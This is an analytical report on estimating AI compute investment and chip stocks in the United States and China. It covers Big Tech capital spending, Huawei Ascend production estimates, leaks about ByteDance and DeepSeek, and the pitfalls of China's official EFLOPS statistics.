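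Totals of future commitments can also count the same spending twice, on a larger scale. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that seven companies have roughly $3 trillion in commitments not yet on their balance sheets. About $1.1 trillion is for leases and $1.7 trillion for purchases of chips, memory and networking equipment. The seven include Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell to the other five. If Google has promised to buy TPUs from Broadcom, and Broadcom has promised to buy memory for them, the total includes that memory twice. Data center developers also borrow against large technology companies' leases, so adding those loans to the total would count the lease payments twice.

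The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gives a lower total of about $2.4 trillion. It covers only Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but it combines commitments with capital spending. Neither total is a forecast of one year's investment. Companies can renegotiate contracts, and some of the money has little to do with chips. Alphabet's purchase commitments, for example, cover electricity and video rights as well as servers. Estimates for a single year also differ. The four companies' own plans for 2026 add up to $720 billion to $740 billion. The data company FactSet arrived at almost $800 billion by including finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

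American companies' plans are visible years ahead. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* charts planned AI computing capacity up to 2030 for the United States, the European Union and the rest of the world, but leaves out China for lack of information about projects planned there.

### What Chinese companies report

China's large listed technology companies publish what they have already spent. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent is listed in Hong Kong. Foreign companies listed in New York file an audited annual report with the American regulator, but not the quarterly reports (10-Qs) required of American companies. Hong Kong requires accounts only every six months. All three companies still publish quarterly results.

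Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It reported capital expenditure of 31.5 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) for the quarter to September 2025, almost exactly the pace needed to keep that promise. Tencent reported 13.0 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) for the same quarter, 24% less than a year earlier. The four American companies spent about $114 billion that quarter, about 18 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent together.

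Tencent's managers attributed the decline in capital spending to the limited supply of AI chips. An American company's capital spending is a fair guide to how much computing power it wants, allowing for delays in construction and delivery. In China, spending can instead reflect how many chips companies can get under export controls and from domestic factories, so it may fall even when demand does not.

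Chinese companies' accounts have much the same gaps as American ones. Alibaba does not report how many AI chips it buys, and it operates data centers outside China. The larger difference is that ByteDance, one of China's biggest buyers of AI chips, is not listed on a stock exchange and so does not have to publish accounts.

Unlike American companies, China's state-controlled telecom operators publish budgets with a separate item for computing. China Mobile planned 151.2 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2025, including 37.3 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) for computing. That computing budget is larger than Alibaba's total capital expenditure in the quarter to September. However, the item covers more than AI, and the budgets do not show how many of the machines contain AI chips.

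The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, show spending on computing power that capital expenditure leaves out. Both companies rent much of their computing power, so they record the cost of training models as research expenses. Zhipu spent about 1.1 billion yuan ($160 million) on computing services in the first half of 2025, which was over 70% of its research spending and about six times its revenue. The figure helps show how much computing power one developer can afford, but adding it to total Chinese investment would count the same chips twice, because the cloud companies that rent them out have already paid for them.

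### State money

The most widely quoted comparison of AI investment comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. It counts only AI investment in privately held companies, which in 2024 came to $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. It therefore excludes Alibaba's 380 billion yuan and the capital expenditure of Microsoft and Amazon.

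Spending reports also leave out much Chinese state support. Some of it comes through guidance funds, which are investment funds that central or local governments set up with public money, usually hoping to attract private investors as well. The largest in the chip industry is the third phase of the national semiconductor fund, which started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. It supports chip production in general, so only part of it belongs in an AI total. A guidance fund may also raise or invest less than its announced size, and adding its full size to the spending of the companies it finances counts some money twice.

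Local governments subsidize the use of computing power as well as its construction. A computing voucher covers part of what a company pays to rent AI chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of these vouchers in July 2025. Vouchers lower the renter's costs and raise the cloud company's revenue, but a database of private investment wouldn't record them because no investment deal takes place.

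In mid-2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that China's AI capital spending would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) that year. They expected the government to provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), which could be as much as two thirds of the total. China publishes no consolidated account of its AI spending that could be used to check the estimate. If the forecast is roughly right, the AI Index's figure of $9.3 billion for 2024 captured only a small part of Chinese investment. The index's American figure also far understated total investment, since Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on long-lived assets in 2024.

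American governments subsidize the industry too, mostly through tax breaks for data centers and grants for chip factories. Some of these subsidies lower the spending that companies report. Amazon, for example, subtracts the incentives it receives from its purchases of property and equipment, so the published figure is lower than what it paid its suppliers.

### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI uses capital spending, along with other financial disclosures and analysts' estimates, to work out which companies own the chips that makers have sold. Going directly from spending to a number of chips requires an assumption about how much of the money goes on them. For Microsoft's quarter to September 2026, the calculation could run as follows:

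- $45.2 billion × 75% = $33.9 billion for short-lived assets
- $33.9 billion × 60% to 80% = $20 billion to $27 billion for AI chips
- at 67,000 H100e per billion dollars = 1.4 million to 1.8 million H100e

The second step is a guess, since Microsoft does not report spending on AI chips separately from spending on ordinary processors, memory and storage. The third step uses Epoch AI's average price for B200 systems in 2024, but Microsoft also buys other chips at other prices. The result is the computing power Microsoft might have bought for all its data centers, including those outside the United States.

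Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which allows a rough check on the guess. At that rate, Amazon would install about 570,000 chips in a quarter, or one for every $90,000 that AWS spent. At the same 2024 prices, a B200 in a larger system cost about $37,000, and Amazon's own chips cost much less. AI chips would then account for at most about 40% of AWS's capital expenditure, compared with the 45% to 60% assumed for Microsoft. The true share could be higher if Amazon is buying chips faster than it installs them. Applying 40% to Microsoft would lower the estimate of its computing power to 1.2 million H100e.

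The same method gives a much lower result for a Chinese company, because the chips it can buy deliver less computing power per dollar:

| Chip | Price basis | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 systems | 2024 average | 67,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $22,000–30,000 per chip | 33,000–45,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 2025 average, about $8,500 | 31,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 average | 12,000 |

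The Siyuan 590 figure rises to 41,000 if the higher estimate of the chip's speed is correct. The H20 is more useful for inference than its position implies.

In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $35 billion, eight times Alibaba's. If both companies had spent the same share of their capital expenditure on AI chips, with Microsoft buying B200 systems and Alibaba buying Siyuan 590s, Microsoft would have added about 17 times as much computing power. Comparing only their spending would therefore have understated the gap in added computing power by about half.

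## Unlisted companies: what leaks and analysts reveal

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is owned by its employees and is not listed on any stock exchange. It publishes an annual report but does not disclose how many Ascend chips it makes or sells. ByteDance and DeepSeek publish even less. Outsiders therefore rely on anonymous sources who talk to journalists, on analysts who track suppliers, and on officials who occasionally give a figure.

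### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei sold two main models of AI chip in 2025. The older 910B contains one die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and the 910C contains two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the year's output at 805,000 chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the two models. Mizuho, a Japanese securities firm, also estimated a total of 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

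Press leaks gave lower numbers. Early in 2025, Financial Times sources said Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, according to TechPowerUp. In September, Bloomberg's sources gave a figure of about 300,000 910Cs, in a story Gulf News published as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The lowest number came from US Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who told Congress in June that production capacity would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

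The last column of the table converts these figures at 0.32 H100e per 910B and 0.8 per 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 570,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Financial Times | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 180,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 240,000 for the 910C alone |
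| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer | 160,000 at most |

Bernstein's total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but the computing power is almost a third lower because Bernstein expected fewer 910Cs. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs is closer to Bernstein's total than it looks, because Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would have up to 1 million dies in 2025. The 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, and the other 400,000 could go into 400,000 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 chips.

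The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI thinks this is possible, and the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in a letter to the commerce secretary, described the figure as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Such a count would leave out many chips. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

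### Dies and memory as limits

Huawei cannot finish more chips than it has parts for, so analysts estimate the parts:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of chips that work after assembly.

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI's best estimates for 2024 and 2025 total 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Those chips need 1.9 million dies, or about 2.4 million if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years, so the Commerce Department's estimate of domestic production and SemiAnalysis's estimate of finished chips could both be right.

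In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire raises the possibility that few or none of these chips contain dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. Patel and colleagues instead think that SMIC made Ascend dies in large numbers in 2025, but that Huawei could not use many of them because it lacked enough memory. They call the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

Repetition makes some of the evidence about TSMC look stronger than it is. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel said he had not been able to verify a claim that Huawei received over $500 million of wafers for the Ascend in one year. Epoch AI later gave roughly the same sum without that caveat.

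SMIC's own output is harder to estimate because it depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times' sources said the yield had risen from 20% to 40% within a year, while Mizuho put it at around 30% for the 910C. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If SMIC supplied Huawei with 5,000 wafers a month, it would produce about 960,000 working dies a year at a 20% yield and 1.9 million at 40%. SMIC publishes neither its yield nor Huawei's share of its wafers.

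Memory is the tighter limit. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. By SemiAnalysis's count, China acquired 13 million stacks before the American controls took effect at the end of 2024, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI calculates how much of this stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- 13 million stacks × 80% (Huawei's assumed share) × 16 GB = 166 million GB
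- 300,000 910Bs at 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs at 128 GB = 97 million GB in finished chips
- 97 million ÷ 80% packaging yield = 122 million GB used
- the remaining 45 million GB × 80% ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 more 910Cs

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips. The calculation also assumes that Huawei made 610,000 910Cs, and shows only that it had enough memory for them.

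### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It relied mainly on SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed. The interval seems too narrow, since Bernstein's mix of chips comes to 390,000 H100e, below that range. In effect, it reflects only the uncertainty that remains if SemiAnalysis is roughly right.

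SemiAnalysis expected output to fall in 2026. Once the foreign memory ran out, Chinese factories would make only about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's latest estimate for the year is instead 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e:

| Model | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
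| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei got around the shortage by designing the 950PR to work without HBM, so the memory limit no longer applied to half its chips. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading models, and the 950PR does have only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. It mainly suits the stage at which a model processes a prompt, before it generates a response.

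Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but the match offers only limited support because half of the total comes from a leak. Two insiders described those 750,000 950PRs in a story carried by RTHK (2026). Epoch AI also calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative, and that estimate affects both the 910C figure and the last row. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited a much lower forecast from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e each.

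Huawei's AI chip revenue provides another check on Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* relays a Financial Times story that put the 2025 figure at $7.5 billion. The implied growth of 60% is close to the 66% in Epoch AI's estimates, but the 2025 revenue fits the estimated amount of computing power less well. Dividing $7.5 billion by 530,000 H100e gives about $14,000 per H100e, whereas Cambricon's customers paid about $33,000. At Cambricon's price, the same revenue would correspond to only 230,000 H100e.

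Some of the difference may come from chips that Huawei did not sell. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei reserved about 100,000 of its 300,000 910Cs for its own cloud unit and possibly for state-linked projects. If Huawei kept a third of all its computing power, the implied price rises to $21,000 per H100e. Huawei may also charge less than Cambricon. The revenue figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but it fits a lower estimate at least as well.

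### ByteDance's budgets

Anonymous sources have disclosed ByteDance's spending plans to the press. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a budget of about $12 billion for AI infrastructure that year, including 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) for chips in China. The same month, Reuters reported a budget of more than 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) for all capital expenditure. In December the Financial Times put ByteDance's spending for 2025 at about 150 billion yuan and its plan for 2026 at 160 billion ($23 billion), including 85 billion ($12 billion) for AI processors. The December figure for 2025 is close to the one Reuters reported in January, but this is weak confirmation because both may come from the same internal budget.

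At the prices of an H200 or a Siyuan 590, one company's reported chip budget of 85 billion yuan would buy between 370,000 and 540,000 H100e, about as much computing power as Huawei produced in all of 2025.

Suppliers' accounts provide a partial check on ByteDance's 2025 plan. According to the Financial Times, about 60% of the 40 billion yuan, or 24 billion, would go to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Cambricon earned only 6.5 billion yuan from all its data center customers that year, and its largest customer spent 1.7 billion. ByteDance would therefore have had to spend at least 17.5 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) with Huawei and smaller companies, equal to about a third of Huawei's reported AI chip revenue. Yet RTHK reported in March 2026 that Chinese technology companies were only then planning to use Ascends more extensively. ByteDance probably bought fewer Chinese chips than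 it had planned, even if the overall budget was right.

Another supplier, CXMT, may soon provide better evidence because it now has to publish accounts. CXMT is China's largest memory maker and had just listed its shares when it signed a $7 billion supply agreement with ByteDance in the summer of 2026.

### What DeepSeek has, and what it has used

DeepSeek describes how it trains its models but does not publish how many chips it has. According to its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The often-quoted $5.6 million is the notional cost of renting the chips for those hours and excludes earlier experiments. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, made up of roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

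These two figures are compatible, because a training run uses only part of a company's chips. The 50,000 chips come to about 24,500 H100e, and the V3 run would have used 8% of that. The published figure is therefore little help in judging whether SemiAnalysis was right.

In July 2026, a transcript circulated of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) compared this claim with the chips' specifications and found that the allocation would equal 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwells if the chips were all 910Cs, or about 3,100 to 3,600 if they were all 950s. Liang's four-to-one ratio falls between these estimates, and the fleet equals 8,000 to 12,800 H100 equivalents.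 The ratio does not hold for training large models, where Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips.

Cunningham also checked whether 16,000 chips could serve DeepSeek's users. Revenue and published prices imply demand of 3 to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. With downtime included, the chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller one. The claim is therefore plausible, but the ranges are so wide that half as many chips might also be enough.

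Bloomberg said that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was reportedly frustrated that confidential discussions had become public, which supports the transcript's authenticity. Even if the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek's total chip count is unknown, because the 16,000 covers only Huawei chips and the company still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

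Technical papers can be more useful than leaks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, each with less than 80 gigabytes of memory. The memory figure rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the chips were the 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculated from the size of the model and its training data that 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days to train it, so the claim is at least feasible.

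### How far to trust a leak

Almost everyone who publishes a figure for Huawei has an interest in how high or low it is. Nvidia's case for selling in China is stronger if Huawei looks like a serious rival. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026), Jensen Huang called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants". McGuire notes that concerns about Chinese competition helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales. Supporters of export controls can point to a low figure as proof that the controls work, as the House Select Committee on the CCP did with the 200,000 figure. But a high figure can also help them, if it shows how much Huawei gained from loopholes the government could close.

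Huawei benefits when customers believe it can deliver. In November 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that by Huawei's own statistics the Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the technology outlet 快科技 (2026). Xu gave no volumes, and Nvidia was selling so little there that the statement could be true at almost any estimate of Huawei's output.

McGuire gets around this problem by assuming a high figure for Huawei's output. Even if Huawei made 800,000 910Cs in 2025, it would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. The conclusion that Huawei is far behind is therefore safe, but estimating China's total still requires the actual number. McGuire's article also shows how estimates get garbled in retelling. It describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. It also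 attributes to SemiAnalysis a 2025 forecast of 200,000 to 300,000, which resembles the firm's forecast for 2026.

Few leaked chip numbers have been checked against firm evidence. One exception is the press estimate that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, which fits Cambricon's accounts almost exactly. TechInsights' teardowns confirmed that Huawei used foreign dies and memory, but teardowns cannot show the quantities. The Financial Times' figure of 400,000 Ascends for 2025 now looks too low, but only compared with other estimates. Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 may have been accurate when published, but six months later the reported plan centered on the 950PR, and Epoch AI now expects 430,000 910Cs.

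### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also private, and they rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore describes estimates of the computing power developers use rather than own. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an incentive to look large when they raise money.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s. The same power could run about 950,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 2.4 million H100s. OpenAI did not disclose its mix of chips. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to 1 million of Google's TPUs, but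 did not say when all of them would be running.

Outsiders can check statements like these against suppliers' disclosures more easily in the United States than in China. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive named Anthropic as the customer behind $21 billion of orders for TPU systems. Amazon counted 1.4 million Trainium2s, so Anthropic could not have been using more than that at the time. OpenAI's main cloud suppliers are listed and publish accounts. Huawei's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, is also listed, but it does not publish how much it makes for Huawei.

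## China's official computing statistics and the missing American ones

Chinese companies disclose less about their chips than American companies do, but the Chinese government publishes a national total for AI computing power, and the American government does not. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) updates this total every few months and calls it "intelligent computing capacity". It is measured in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion calculations per second at 16-bit precision, so one EFLOPS corresponds to about 1,011 H100e.

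| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e | Average rise per quarter (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 405,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 295,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 306,000 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million | |

*China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports the figure for June 2025. A vice minister announced the year-end figure in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and the March figure in April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua (2026) labels the latest figure "FP16" (16-bit), and Chinese sources use the same label for the three earlier figures. The target comes from the ministry's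 new five-year plan, as summarized in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). To reach it, capacity would have to grow about 40% a year from mid-2026, compared with 177% in the preceding twelve months.

The conversion to H100e assumes that the ministry uses the same kind of peak speed as Western analysts. Nvidia's data sheets also list a higher 16-bit speed for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the calculation. It is unclear from the ministry's announcements which kind of speed Chinese operators report. If they report the higher kind, the true number of H100e could be as little as half the one in the table.

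### What the figure covers

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines computing power as the ability of a data center's servers to process data and output the result. It divides this power into general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing power. Intelligent computing runs on graphics processors and other specialized chips, a category broad enough to include many old and weak ones that independent estimates leave out. The plan does not specify a number format or whether a server must be running to count.

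The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the ministry, has published more about methods. Its 2023 white paper on computing power estimates the world's stock from sales of equipment:

computing power = the sum over the past six years of (servers shipped in a year × their average computing power)

For AI, it counts only AI servers and converts the result to 32-bit precision. CAICT's blue paper of January 2025 gives two totals for all types of computing in China in 2023. Counting data centers gives 230 EFLOPS, and counting equipment shipped gives 435, of which 290 was for AI. The official count for the end of 2024, a year later, put AI computing at only 90 EFLOPS. If all these figures are in 32-bit terms, as they appear to be, switching from one method to the other could triple the national figure even if China added no chips. The ministry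 has not explained which method produces the 16-bit series.

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If the ministry still follows that convention, its total excludes the H200s stored in Hong Kong and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The 90 EFLOPS for 2024 can't be used to extend the series because it was measured in a different number format from the later figures. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives it as part of a national total of 280 EFLOPS, which the National Data Administration's report for 2024 labels as 32-bit. Three months later, the figure for AI alone was 748 EFLOPS, about eight times as high, because the format had changed. An A100 can do 16 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, and an H20 about three times as many, so a factor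 of eight is plausible for a mixture of chips. Comparing targets with later figures can cause the same error. The 2023 plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS in 2025, with 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI. Comparing that with the reported 1,590 EFLOPS would wrongly suggest that China had reached 15 times its target.

### Who collects the data

Several agencies compile the statistics. The National Data Administration credits the 280 EFLOPS figure jointly to itself, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In mid-2025, MIIT put AI computing power at 788 EFLOPS and the data administration put it at about 780. Later figures differ more. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of a national data institute as giving 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, 10% more than MIIT's 2,185. The difference equals 217,000 H100e.

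The government is also connecting data centers to platforms that monitor them and can send them work. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the first ten provincial platforms joined a national one in August 2025. The plan was to have 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. Guangdong, one of the biggest users of computing power, was not in the first group. CGTN (2026) reports that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS by March 2026, about 72% of the official total. The other 510 EFLOPS, or roughly 520,000 H100e, must come from other reports or from estimates.

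The state cannot necessarily use the chips in connected facilities. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) describes a national trial platform that monitors 1,129 facilities but can assign work to only 110 EFLOPS of computing power, 7% of the total at the end of 2025.

China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (September 2026) reported MIIT's announcement that coordinated monitoring now covered the whole country. Local documents give some idea of what this involves. In a 2026 call for partners, Shanghai's data bureau requires suppliers that join its platform to report the type and scale of their computing resources. The technical specification for Xiamen's platform provides for daily reports. But joining Shanghai's platform is voluntary, and MIIT's plan for linking computing resources concerns "public" computing power, which may leave out clusters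 that companies keep for themselves, possibly including ByteDance's own data centers.

Provinces and cities publish totals as well. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 data centers with a total of 88.29 EFLOPS, including 65.51 for AI. Lian (2026) reports 125 EFLOPS for Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, 96% of it for AI. These totals do not always cover the same things. Shenzhen's 62 EFLOPS, which CAICT quotes in its November 2025 report on AI infrastructure, includes data centers still under construction. Qingdao has about 8.3 EFLOPS of its own, according to Zheng and Wang, but lists more than 33 on its dispatch platform. The rest presumably belongs to data centers elsewhere, so adding up the totals from different cities' platforms would count some chips twice.

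### The jump in late 2025

The official total rose by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025, equivalent to 811,000 H100e. Almost no American chips were entering China lawfully at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in the whole year, and Nvidia's last quarter of H20 sales before the April ban added 60,000. ChinaTalk's figures for all other Chinese designers come to about 205,000 across all years. Even if all these chips had gone into service between July and December, they would total 795,000, slightly less than the reported rise. Half of Huawei's output for the year, a more realistic share for those six months, is only 265,000.

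The industry did not expect such a jump either. In August 2025, People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) reported a forecast from a national computing conference that capacity would grow by more than 40% that year. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, according to Gu (2025). Their 2024 estimate is close to the ministry's figure of 748 the following March, but the ministry's figure for the end of 2025 was 53% above their forecast.

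Delayed installation explains part of the difference. Between March and June 2025 the official figure rose by 40,000 H100e, although Huawei alone was probably making three times that amount each quarter. Some of those chips may have entered the statistics months later, after operators installed or reported them. But delays only move chips from one period to another, and the calculation above already allows for an extreme delay.

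Wider coverage fits the timing better. The provinces began connecting to the national platform in August 2025, and a data center that had run unrecorded for two years would have appeared as new capacity when it was first counted. The later figures also suggest a one-time catch-up. In the first half of 2026 the total rose by about 600,000 H100e, much closer to the known supply. Half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 440,000, and other Chinese chip designers were growing fast.

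Definitions may also have changed. CAICT's November report puts the eight national hubs, the regions where the government wants data centers to cluster, at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025. AI accounted for 80.8% of that, or 174 EFLOPS, which was less than a quarter of national AI capacity. A year later, according to CGTN, the hubs' share was more than 80%. If the two shares were comparable, AI capacity outside the hubs would have fallen from 574 EFLOPS to less than 376 during a building boom. More likely, the hub figures use different number formats or different hub boundaries.

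Deliberate overstatement is harder to test. Local officials have a reason to report high numbers, because CAICT ranks provinces by computing power and officials advertise the results. Hebei has celebrated two years in first place, and Hohhot promotes its top rank for green computing. If operators hide smuggled chips from the monitoring platforms, the statistics would understate computing power, but smuggled chips that do appear in the statistics could account for some of the rise.

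The evidence suggests that the reported rise of 811,000 H100e reflects a change in what the government counted more than it reflects new chips. The year-end total of 1.61 million H100e is more plausible than the rise. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese-made chips and lawful imports add up to about 1.35 million, so the official total leaves room for only modest numbers of smuggled and older chips. The official figure is therefore useful as a rough check on the total, but the difference between two dates is not a reliable measure of how many chips China obtained.

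### Rated speed and actual work

The official figure adds up what chips could do at full speed. CAICT considers a cluster good if it reaches 40% to 50% of its theoretical speed when training large models. Clusters outside China also fall short of their peak, and H100e measures peak speed too, so adjusting only the Chinese figure would distort a comparison with America. Idle chips are a separate problem. CAICT gives no national average for usage, but it reports that usage varies widely between AI data centers and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned companies as needing improvement.

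Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a "utilization rate" of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities, but the Chinese term, 上架率, means the share of rack space that contains equipment. It doesn't measure how much that equipment is used, so a data center whose racks were all full of idle servers would have a rate of 100%. The percentage also covers computing facilities of all kinds, not just those for AI.

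### "Dark compute" and the TOP500

In April 2026 The Star ran a South China Morning Post story titled *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The story compares the ministry's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the computing power of the Chinese machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that those machines totaled about 0.31 EFLOPS.

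The two numbers share a unit but measure different things. The ministry's total covers AI data centers across the country, while the TOP500 lists individual machines whose owners choose to submit results. The ministry adds up peak speeds at 16-bit precision, whereas the TOP500 uses measured speeds on Linpack, a test that solves large systems of equations at 64-bit precision. AI chips are much slower at 64 bits because their designers have little reason to optimize for it.

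The article says that the figures are not directly comparable and converts 1,882 EFLOPS to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS at the stricter standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. The converted figures are probably still too high, because they assume that a chip does 8 to 16 times as many 16-bit as 64-bit calculations. That is about right for an H100, but the factor for an H20 is nearly 150. The computing power was also not "dark", since a vice minister had announced it at a press conference.

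The same method would find hidden computing power in America, because cloud companies don't need to enter their data centers in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held the equivalent of about 14 million Nvidia H100 chips worldwide at the end of 2025, or 14,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits. That is nearly 8,000 times the 1.8 EFLOPS of El Capitan, the American machine then at the top of the list.

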